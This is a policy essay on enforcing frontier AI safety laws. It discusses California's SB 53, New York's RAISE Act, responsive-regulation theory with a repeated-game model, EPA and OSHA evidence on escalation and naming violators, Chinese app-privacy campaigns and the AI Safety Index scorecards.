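SB 53 took effect in California on 1 January 2026. It requires the reports described earlier, prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not let officials test a model, demand its source code or order a developer to withdraw it. The attorney general therefore learns of most violations only if a developer, an employee or an outsider reports them.

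A developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the law requires the developer to follow it. Each company can therefore choose methods that suit its models, but it also has a reason to write vaguely, because a prosecutor cannot easily prove that a company broke an unclear promise.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors have good reasons for such silence, but it left other developers unable to tell whether the state was checking frameworks against actual releases. Shimshack and Ward found that in the paper industry, visible fines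 against one mill changed behaviour at the others.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended law was set to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the state could not have enforced it by December 2026. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

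The attorney general of New York will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, a hundredth of the EU's ceiling. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the state would have to prove each violation.

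The amended act also creates an office for AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers in the state. California left enforcement to its attorney general, who has many other laws to enforce. A dedicated office has more reason to examine AI developers when there has been no recent incident, and it can build up knowledge of each company. The new office could become the closest American counterpart to the AI Office, though with much weaker powers over the models.

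### Sweeps and scandals

Western regulators also enforce in bursts. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The other three were against schemes that promised buyers large incomes from online shops run using AI.

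The FTC had brought at least one of these cases months earlier, so the operation was partly a way to publicise work already under way. Such publicity can be useful, because a small company that would miss a single lawsuit may hear of a named crackdown. But frontier developers could learn little about safety from the operation, because all five cases rested on ordinary consumer law and none concerned whether a company had tested a powerful model or secured its weights. The deterrent also weakened in December 2025, when the FTC, under new leadership, set aside its order against Rytr.

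Regulators acted faster in January 2026, when three authorities opened formal investigations into Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, within about two weeks. Users had used it to create sexualised images of real people, some of them apparently children. The British communications regulator Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that the European Commission opened its own that month, under the Digital Services Act.

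X restricted the image tool in mid-January, before any of these inquiries had reached a finding. The regulators probably deserve some credit, although X also faced public anger and the threat of bans in several countries. The episode suggests that sudden, concentrated attention can change a visible feature quickly. However, that attention came after the harm, and the regulators could confirm the fault by looking at pictures users had posted. A missing test for biological weapons risk would have been much harder for them to spot.

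In the Chinese campaigns, the CAC chose its targets and announced its dates in advance, whereas the authorities in the Grok case responded separately to the same news. A developer cannot prepare for such a burst of enforcement by behaving well for four known months. But it can reasonably guess that officials will leave it alone until something embarrassing becomes public, so it has more reason to avoid scandals than to fix faults that outsiders cannot see.

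### Outside assessment by consent

The August questionnaires included questions about independent outside testing. An assessor with access to a developer's internal records can check whether its published account is accurate. An official who only confirms that a risk report exists would not notice if the report understated the risk.

A developer that grants this access voluntarily can also set conditions on what the assessor may publish. It may have a serious reason to withhold evidence, since details of its security could help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement without seeing the evidence.

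A developer with something to hide can refuse an outside assessment or stop cooperating after an unfavourable one, so the public will know least about the companies that most need inspecting. The EU could partly address this problem because, under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and can fine a provider that refuses them access. Those experts could examine evidence too sensitive to publish, and the developer would no longer decide alone whether outsiders see it.

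## The case for escalating penalties step by step

Campaigns and evenly scheduled inspections both treat careful and careless developers alike. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should instead start with persuasion, then escalate or ease off depending on how the company behaves. If a developer corrects a fault after a phone call, the regulator stays friendly. If the developer ignores the call, the regulator issues a formal order, then a fine, and may eventually revoke its right to operate.

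The theory is an alternative to both campaign and continuous enforcement because it bases the intensity of enforcement on companies' conduct instead of a schedule. But it still depends on steady detection. A regulator that stops checking for eight months cannot tell which companies kept their promises, so it has no basis for raising or lowering their penalties.

### The enforcement pyramid

The theory's main device is the enforcement pyramid, which ranks sanctions from advice at the base to loss of licence at the top. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) drew a six-layer pyramid that they thought might suit pollution, workplace safety or nursing homes, but not banking.

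| Layer, from the base up | What the regulator does | Why a company might comply at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains the rule and asks for a correction | It wants to obey the law, or had misunderstood it |
| Warning letter | Puts the breach and the next step in writing | It sees that the regulator means to act |
| Civil penalty | Fines the company | The breach no longer pays |
| Criminal prosecution | Takes the company or its managers to court | Managers fear a conviction |
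| Temporary suspension | Shuts the plant or suspends the licence | It earns nothing until it complies |
| Licence revocation | Closes the business for good | It can no longer break the rule |

The regulator moves to a harsher measure only when a milder one has failed, and returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. The measures form a pyramid because most cases should end with the mildest ones, at the base.

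Ayres and Braithwaite give two reasons for trying persuasion first. It takes few resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish "will spend more time in court than in mines". Punishment can also destroy goodwill. Braithwaite had followed inspectors into nursing homes and found that managers often agreed to costly changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers who see themselves as caring for patients resent an inspector who treats them as cheats, and may start to fight every finding.

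Persuasion alone fails with companies that care only about money. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price control agency during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was convincing. Sanctions against a few firms therefore help persuasion work on most of the others.

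The threat has to be credible as well as severe. Some regulators can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the worst offences. Suppose losing its licence would cost a station $1 billion, but the regulator would revoke it in only one case in 1,000. The expected cost of a breach is then $1 million. A $20 million fine imposed in one case in four has an expected cost of $5 million. Mid-level penalties make the threat believable, and the most severe penalty gives companies a reason not to let a dispute escalate that far.

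Ayres and Braithwaite call a regulator that speaks softly but has enormous powers a "benign big gun". An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies found a group of such regulators, including a central bank that could take over other banks. They hardly ever used their powers. The theory predicts this if the threat is enough to make companies comply, but an agency captured by the industry it regulates would also rarely use its powers. The study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

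A regulator can sometimes bluff about how severe its penalties are. British courts imposed tiny fines for water pollution, so inspectors talked to companies about the humiliation of appearing in court and kept quiet about the likely penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this bluff would last in a more litigious country. It would probably not last long against an AI developer with a large legal department either.

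### Why cooperation can hold between self-interested players

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, the political scientist John Scholz (1984) showed that this mixture of leniency and punishment can work even if companies have no sense of duty. He drew on two pollution disputes in California. In one district, a firm and the air pollution agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more cheaply than the scrubber the law required. Scholz estimated that it cut pollution by 100 tons a year for about $2 million. In the other district, the firm and the agency fought for years, and the firm finally installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. He estimated that this cut pollution by no more than 75 tons a year for over $3 million.

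A company and its regulator both gain from cooperating, but each can exploit the other's cooperation. The company can cheat a lenient regulator, and the regulator can require a scrubber after the company has paid for another solution. If they deal with each other only once, each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual conflict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings can make cooperation the better choice, because a company that cheats now may lose the regulator's leniency later.

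Suppose a company gets 5 in any period when it breaks a rule and the regulator is lenient, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when they are in conflict. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next period, so that a payoff of 3 next time is worth 3*w* today. The regulator cooperates until the first breach and then enforces harshly for ever. A company that always complies receives

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

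A company that breaks the rule now gets 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Complying is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w*,

so *w* must be at least 0.5. More generally, if *T* is the payoff from a breach met with leniency, *C* from cooperation and *K* from conflict, compliance holds when

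*w* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *K*).

The payoffs in Scholz's pollution example also give a threshold of 0.5. He estimated that an average industrial firm, with a cost of capital of about 20% a year, had a weight of around 0.8, well above that threshold.

Under permanent conflict, a punished company has nothing to gain by reforming. Scholz therefore favoured tit for tat, in which the regulator punishes a breach but becomes lenient again once the company complies. Because forgiveness makes the punishment milder, a company may try to alternate between cheating and complying. If it gets 0 when it complies while the regulator is still punishing it, alternation brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5 / (1 − *w*²). Steady compliance beats this only if *w* is at least two-thirds. A regulator can discourage alternation by forgiving a company but keeping its record, so that the penalty for its next breach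 starts higher up the pyramid.

A company racing for a decisive lead in AI may give the future too little weight to meet these thresholds. In Scholz's model, that weight, *w*, combines the usual discount on future money with the company's estimate of the chance of another round. Suppose a developer values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's, but sees only a 60% chance that the regulator will still be able to constrain it then. Its weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low for cooperation. If it expects the current round to be the last, its weight is zero.

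The race can also raise the threshold. If early release of an unsafe model is worth 11 instead of 5, the company complies only if it gives future consequences a weight of at least (11 − 3) / (11 − 1) = 0.8. Slow detection lowers the weight a developer gives them. If it discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 a year and expects the regulator to take three years to discover a breach, that weight is only 0.51.

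Harsher conflict can offset some of this. In the original example, lowering the conflict payoff from 1 to −5 cuts the required weight from 0.5 to 0.2. But no future penalty deters a company that puts no weight on the future. Ayres and Braithwaite would then move from deterrence to incapacitation, taking away the company's ability to offend. For an AI developer, that would mean stopping the release or the training run before the company benefits from the breach. Most developers probably care about later years, since they have investors, customers and expensive data centres, but the one closest to a decisive lead may care least.

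### The gains from escalation in US air pollution enforcement

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used something like an enforcement pyramid for air pollution. The EPA and its state counterparts classify plants as compliant, regular violators or "high priority violators", and they inspect and fine high priority violators most. A plant can leave that category only after resolving every outstanding violation.

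Regulators placed a Texas refinery under heavier scrutiny in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants. The next year, the refinery was fined twice as much for a minor release as it had been for similar ones before. The heavier scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and ended in 2013.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using records on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. In their model, a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They used those decisions to infer how burdensome different plants found inspections, fines, high-priority status and the investments themselves. They then simulated how the same plants would behave if the fine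 for a violation no longer depended on the plant's status and the high-priority label imposed no burden of its own.

| Policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual escalation | $320 | $1.53 million |
| No escalation, same average fine | $320 | $4.0 million |
| No escalation, same pollution damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Actual escalation, with fines for high priority violators doubled | about $360 | $1.48 million |

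Removing escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if average fines stayed the same. To hold damage at its actual level without escalation, regulators would have to raise average fines by 519%. Average fines look small because plants complied in about 96% of quarters.

The last row suggests that having steps matters more than making the top penalty very high. Doubling the heaviest fines moved some plants out of the top category, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, but cut pollution damage by only 3.3%. Fines proportional to the damage also worked less well than escalation. Blundell and colleagues calculated that proportional fines that kept total damage unchanged would cost plants almost five times as much as the actual system.

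Escalation reduces fines because it gives a plant time to fix its first violation. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time. If the regulator fines every violation in every period, the fine must be at least $125,000 to make the repair worthwhile, since the repair reduces the next expected fine by only 80%. Ignoring new violations, a plant that repairs at once pays $125,000 for the original violation and, on average, another $25,000 because some repairs fail. If the regulator instead fines only plants that had an unresolved violation and did not invest in a repair, the threat of a fine slightly above $100,000 is enough, and plants that repair pay no fines. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows a two-period model in an appendix by Blundell and colleagues.

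This saving requires the regulator to be able to tell whether a company has really invested, which is harder with safety testing than with a scrubber. The first violation must also be tolerable, because a plant that makes the repair is not fined for that violation.

The estimates come from a simulation, and no regulator switched escalation off. The researchers inferred most investments from EPA records showing that a violation had been resolved, so they missed many small improvements, and they had detailed pollution data for only some plants and years. They also kept the actual inspection policy in the simulation, so the results do not compare escalation with a campaign. Even if the true effects are half as large, the results are strong evidence that a regulator should treat repeat violators differently, at least where companies expect to deal with that regulator for many years.

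### How often regulators escalate

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls Ayres and Braithwaite's model of regulatory enforcement arguably the most influential recent one. Regulators seem to follow it much less often than scholars discuss it. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how Australian firms perceived a regulator's reactions and their own during an investigation. They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening.

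Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. Nielsen and Parker also tested a "restorative justice" version of responsive regulation, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm. They found clearer evidence that this version improved firms' attitudes, but it did not improve their behaviour. An AI regulator may care more about behaviour if it wants a particular test done before a release, but it also needs developers to have good attitudes if it cannot check most of what they do.

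Firms reported so little tit for tat that the study is better evidence of how rarely regulators use it than of how well it would work. In related research on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that firms managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. Only a minority of firms saw the regulator as responsive. Both studies rely on what firms perceived, and a firm that already takes the law seriously may be more inclined to call its regulator fair.

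The EPA's system shows that regulators can escalate regularly if they have written categories and conditions for leaving them. An individual official who must decide whether a company deserves harsher treatment has reasons to hesitate, including the risk of losing an appeal and having to work with the same managers next year.

### Baldwin and Black's criticisms

In *Really responsive regulation* (2008), the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black think the pyramid is too narrow a guide. They discuss a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. A rule for responding to one uncooperative firm does not solve that problem. They want regulators to respond to a firm's culture and commercial setting as well, to the limits of their own institutions, and to evidence about whether their methods are working.

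Critics' most serious objection to step-by-step escalation for AI concerns catastrophic risks. Escalation gives a company several chances to comply, which a regulator cannot offer when one violation could cause a disaster. A developer that leaves the weights of a dangerous model unprotected, for example, may do irreversible harm before it receives a warning letter.

Defenders can reply that the regulator may start partway up the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves accept that a state has the resources to punish the most serious offences automatically. This reply works, but it changes the theory, because the starting point now depends on the possible harm as well as the company's conduct. Someone has to decide in advance which breaches skip the lower steps. For AI, the regulator might respond to a late report with a conversation first, but it should immediately order a company to stop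 if it releases a model without a required test for weapons risks.

Baldwin and Black also point out that competition or an industry's culture may influence a firm more than the regulator does. In the race between AI developers, for example, a company that fears falling behind may cooperate in meetings and still cut its testing short. Escalating penalties can help if they apply to all the main competitors, since no developer then falls behind by complying. They help less when a rival in another country faces a weaker regulator.

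Returning to milder enforcement can be as hard as escalating, because a company that has just paid a large fine may no longer trust the officials who imposed it. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest treating enforcement as a series of episodes. The regulator punishes a breach firmly, then starts the next episode without a grudge but remembers what it has learned. Politicians do much the same when they compete for their party's nomination and then work together, though Ayres and Braithwaite admit that companies may bear grudges for longer.

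They also acknowledge the risk of capture. The conditions that favour cooperation, such as a small number of companies and frequent contact with the same inspectors, also favour corruption. Frontier AI already has few companies, and close supervision would bring frequent contact with the same inspectors. They propose giving public interest groups a formal role in enforcement, so that officials cannot quietly keep a friendly company at the lowest step of enforcement. California has only a weak, informal version of this, in complaints such as the Midas Project's against OpenAI.

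### A pyramid for AI developers

AI laws already contain many of the necessary sanctions, though no government has arranged them as a full pyramid.

| Step, from the base up | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Compliance dialogues | None in SB 53 | Self-inspection and compliance advice |
| Formal demand | Requests for information, model evaluations, orders to correct a breach | None in SB 53 | Summonses and orders to correct a breach |
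| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | Fines for refusing to correct a breach |
| Limit on the product | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None in SB 53 | Removal from app stores |
| Closure of the business | None | None | Possible for companies that refuse to correct violations |

The EU's pyramid is the most complete of the three for safety testing and security. China's has harsher penalties at the top, but its regulator has used it mainly for content, registration and labelling. California's has only one step, a mild penalty. The California law resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. In their version, the state must also approve the rules, so a developer could not protect itself with a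 vague safety framework.

Neither the EU nor California has a formal category for repeat violators like the EPA's. New York's law comes closest, because it sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations than for a first one. A developer in a repeat-violator category could face more frequent evaluations and higher fines until it had fixed every open breach and an outside assessor had confirmed the fixes. The European Commission promises gentler treatment to companies that sign its Code of Practice, but a responsive regulator would base that treatment on how well they kept their commitments.

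The EU also lacks a quick, modest penalty for minor breaches, such as a fixed daily charge for a late incident report. If officials consider the full fining procedure too much trouble for a late report, companies will learn that they can report late without penalty. But companies could treat a small automatic charge as a business expense, so officials would need to impose the next, heavier penalty on those that are persistently late.

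The most important gap in the range of penalties is near the top. A recall does not stop a developer from training its next model, and the AI Office may lack the power to intervene before release. Neither the EU nor California licenses frontier developers, so there is no licence to suspend. A general licence would formally fill that gap, but revoking it could cut off millions of users at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it, just as regulators hesitate to take a television station off the air. A power to pause one training run, or to restrict one unreleased model until the developer has fixed a specified fault, would be easier to use. Customers could keep their existing models, while the developer would lose time against its rivals, which is the setback a company in a race is most likely to care about.

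## The case for publishing lists of violators

A regulator with weak penalties can still punish a breach by publicizing it. A list of violators costs little to publish, and its supporters mainly argue that it extends the effect of each inspection, since it may influence companies that no inspector has visited. China's regulators publish such lists during campaigns, while the US workplace safety agency has named violators as part of its ordinary inspection work, so the practice suits either style of enforcement.

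### Who reacts to a name on a list

To separate publicity from the rest of the penalty in the deterrence inequality, let *f* cover only official sanctions and *r* what a company loses when others learn of its violation. The company complies when

*p* × (*f* + *r*) > *b*.

California caps fines at $1 million. Under that cap, a developer that saves $2 million by skipping a safety test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught complies only if *r*, the business it would lose by being listed, exceeds $7 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.07% of revenue, so a modest loss of business could deter it more than the fine does.

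Customers can impose this cost. The economist Matthew Johnson recalls in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming* that Starbucks dropped a supplier after a government press release about the supplier's safety violations. Investors can sell their shares, as Biostime's did when Chinese state television criticised the company. Staff may leave or ask for more pay. A 1984 study by Viscusi and O'Connor found that workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher wages and were more likely to quit.

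Rivals may react even if customers and staff never see the list. A manager who has never met an inspector may assume that nobody enforces the rule. When the regulator names a competitor, the manager raises their estimate of *p*.

### Press releases about workplace fines

The best evidence on naming violators comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used these thresholds to estimate the effect of the publicity.

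Johnson looked at factories with penalties just above and just below the threshold at which OSHA was supposed to issue a press release, and compared what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, whereas comparing all the firms that OSHA publicised with all the others would be misleading, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders. Factories on either side of the threshold also had similar records of earlier inspections and violations. OSHA had told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers had no reason to bargain a penalty down to just below it.

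OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. In the data for workplaces within 5 km, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces near factories just above it. If the press releases caused that whole difference, the effect of one release was

0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

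The average was 2.3, so violations fell by 73%. The online appendix to Johnson's paper gives the effect over wider areas.

| Workplaces in the same industry within | Average violations per inspection without the effect | Estimated fall from one press release | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | about 36% |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

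The 73% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 100%. The estimate for 50 km uses about 40 times as many observations, and its interval runs from roughly 8% to 52%. A cautious conclusion is that the releases had a substantial effect over a wide area, but that its size is uncertain.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The number is large because each release reached many workplaces. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson estimated that workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If both figures rest on the same calculation, there were about 280 such workplaces around a typical violator. The 2017 draft of Johnson's paper gave a more conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections, so the ratio depends heavily on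 the method.

One announcement could not be worth 210 inspections in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. If naming one developer improved the conduct of five rivals by 75% as much as inspecting them, the announcement would be worth about four inspections. That would still make it worthwhile, but would not justify replacing inspections with announcements. OSHA also had to inspect a workplace before it could publicise any violations there.

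The effect depended on whether workers could use the information. Where unions were strong, a release cut violations at workplaces within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection, but where unions were weak, the estimated effect was almost zero. Johnson infers that employers improved safety to avoid costly demands from their workers. Releases also had more effect where the main newspaper was small and local, and so more likely to cover them.

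Few AI researchers belong to a union, but their skills are scarce and many could easily find another job, which may give them similar bargaining power. They may already know about the faults a regulator would publicise. If so, they would learn little from public naming, but they could still cite it to their managers.

Nearby workplaces fixed more than the faults they had read about. At workplaces near factories above the threshold, violations of the rules that the publicised factory had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, and so did violations of all other rules. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also fell. The evidence on the publicised factories is weaker. They had significantly fewer violations across all later inspections, but the difference was no longer significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

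### Chinese firms that see others punished

Punishing one company can also change the behaviour of others, according to Xu and Xie's study of listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2021, *Can a Penalty for Environmental Violations Promote Corporate Environmental Governance?* (2025). When regulators penalised violators more often and more severely, other firms in the same industry or region changed their environmental governance. The effect was greater when the punished firm was an industry leader, was state-owned or had close ties to the other firms. It was also greater in competitive industries and in regions with less developed legal systems.

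*Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, by D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, studies how companies reacted when the authorities punished listed state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees. It reports that other state-owned companies in the same place cut their own guarantees more than state-owned companies elsewhere or private companies nearby did. All these companies could have read about the punishment, so information alone does not explain the difference. The reaction was stronger where chief executives had more reason to worry about their careers.

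Punishing one firm can also make others comply less. Chu and Fang (2020), in *Punish one, teach a hundred?*, found that listed firms misstated their finances less after regulators punished them. But seeing the punishment up close did not deter unpunished firms that shared a punished executive with those firms, and their misstatements increased. Perhaps they learned that the penalty was bearable, or the executive brought bad habits along.

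These three studies measure the combined effect of a penalty and the news of it. Johnson's threshold comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity, because factories on either side of it paid almost the same fine. Still, the Chinese research suggests that a regulator should choose a prominent company if it wants others to notice. For AI, naming a leading developer would probably teach its rivals more than naming hundreds of little-known chatbot makers.

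### China's app privacy campaigns

Since 2019, Chinese regulators have publicly named mobile app makers that violate rules. DigiChina's *Chinese Interagency Group Calls Out Apps for Illegally Collecting User Data* (2019) describes how the practice began. In April that year, a working group of several agencies reprimanded 30 apps directly, and all 30 fixed their problems within a month or after a reminder. In July the group published a list of what seem to have been 30 other apps and gave them 30 days to comply. Ten of these, including the Bank of China's app, had no privacy policy. Since direct reprimands had worked on every company that received one, the group probably didn't need to publish the list to make the named companies act. Publication may have been more useful as a warning to other app makers.

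The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then ran larger campaigns with three other agencies, starting new waves in October 2019, August 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how public naming affects software developers. It draws on interviews in autumn 2023 with 18 engineers who had worked on making apps comply. The engineers came from ten cities and from companies with 20 to 200,000 employees.

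By then the agencies had published 36 bulletins, about one every six weeks, each naming dozens or hundreds of apps. Every month or two, officials or private testing firms reviewed a selection of apps already on sale, mostly popular ones. A company typically had five business days to fix a violation and submit a new version, or the app stores would remove the app. The stores also had to review new apps before selling them. By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and at least 3,000 had disappeared from the stores, roughly one in 1,000.

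Jing and colleagues call these campaigns "long-term, ongoing efforts". They were regularised campaigns, but reviews were so frequent that there were few quiet periods, which gave them much in common with continuous enforcement. The campaigns have since continued, and MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* reports that more than 20,000 apps and software components were reviewed in 2026.

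| What the engineers said | Number who raised it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Fewer apps now invade users' privacy | 6 |
| They try to collect only the data the app needs | 7 |
| Different app stores gave conflicting reviews of the same app | 8 |
| New review standards made a compliant app non-compliant | 5 |
| They had to study and track the law themselves | 4 |
| Companies may evade the reviews | 6 |

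One engineer had worked on a flashlight app that, before the campaigns, went into users' calendars and signed them up for unauthorised charges. He thought users could now feel safer. Others described clearer privacy policies and better controls over personalised advertising. Some developers at first resisted the extra work but later accepted it. Engineers also formed online groups where they discussed other companies' violations and shared fixes. Companies could therefore learn from a rival's mistake both that officials were enforcing the rule and how to comply with it.

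Independent reports and academic research support the engineers' account of some of these gains. Jing and colleagues cite findings that after the campaigns began, fewer apps collected device identifiers and more asked for consent. But China also passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2021, so the gains can't all be credited to the campaigns. No one can tell how much the bulletins contributed either, because companies faced publicity and removal from the stores at the same time.

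The conflicting reviews caused much of the frustration. Each store interpreted the official guidelines in its own way and used its own tools. One engineer said that some stores outsourced the work to more than ten testing firms. Two engineers said they struggled to reproduce violations that appeared only on the store's test phones. Another said that the standards changed within a month, so that Bluetooth information now counted as personal data. Some stores told developers which part of the code had caused the problem, while others gave only a general description.

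Engineers with no legal training did much of this work. They had to interpret the rules, build testing tools, persuade reviewers that some findings were wrong and chase the suppliers of faulty components, often within the five days. Larger companies more often paid for outside testing before submitting an app. Some employers cut the pay or bonuses of engineers whose code had triggered a violation, even when the business model was to blame. When a company is publicly named, its managers can pass the pressure down to staff who have little power to change the product.

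Several engineers also described companies faking compliance for reviewers. One said that large companies commonly switched off intrusive functions while an app was under review and restored them after approval. Others said that companies added plausible wording to their privacy policies to justify collecting data they did not need. The interviews cannot show how common these practices are, but a list based on the same reviews would miss any company that used them successfully.

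The study has serious limits, which Jing and colleagues discuss. They interviewed no officials or app store staff, recruited most participants through online groups about privacy compliance, and relied on what engineers remembered and chose to tell them. No participant criticised the central government directly, possibly because they feared for their careers. Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, supported the research. The table shows how many participants raised each point, which is a poor estimate of how many engineers across the industry would agree with it. The interviews are better evidence of how the campaigns worked inside companies than of how much they improved privacy.

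### Scorecards for frontier developers

No regulator regularly publishes a list of frontier developers that have broken safety rules, but private organisations have partly filled the gap with scorecards. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

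A scorecard names good performers as well as bad ones, and many of its criteria go beyond the law. Its publisher cannot fine anyone, so *f* is zero in the inequality and the incentive to comply depends on *r*. Low grades are embarrassing even if the publisher doesn't intend them to be. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody".

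In that first edition, from November 2024, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C, and Meta failed. By December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest grade, a C+, according to a news story carried by Magzter. In July 2026 only Anthropic received a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

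Low-scoring companies have responded differently. Meta received a failing grade in 2024 but rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and the experts credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI, which also had a low grade in 2024, fell from fourth place to seventh in 2026, and the institute found no progress. xAI's fall alone would have lifted Meta one place, so Meta's rise overstates its improvement.

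Despite several rounds of public grading, the companies at the top (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) also weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some made the promise depend on what their competitors did. In a race, a company can lose a great deal by keeping such a promise, and a slightly lower grade is unlikely to outweigh that loss.

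Even where companies improved, the grades may not be the reason. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. All five are American or American-owned, and California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also received public grades, but the institute still asks each of them to publish a full framework. The law explains this pattern better than the grades do, although Chinese companies may care less about an American nonprofit's opinion.

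Companies might also have improved without either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider trend of organisations adopting responsible AI policies. A company following this trend would earn better grades over time even if its managers had never read the Index.

The institute could test the effect of its grades experimentally. Nine companies graded on 37 indicators give 333 results. The institute could publish a random half of these and keep the rest private for a year. If companies improved more on the published results, publicity would be the likely cause. The comparison might understate the effect, because a company worried about its overall grade could improve everywhere. Internal records would also help, for example if they showed that a board approved a new test because of a bad grade and before any law required it.

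A second measure would have to establish whether the models had become safer, since the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. Other organisations have started to test this directly. FAR.AI, a research organisation, compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found very large differences. The two models whose safeguards held up came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies in the Index. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another project, which found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own. Both projects are too recent to show whether low-scoring companies improve.

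### Errors, box-ticking and fading attention

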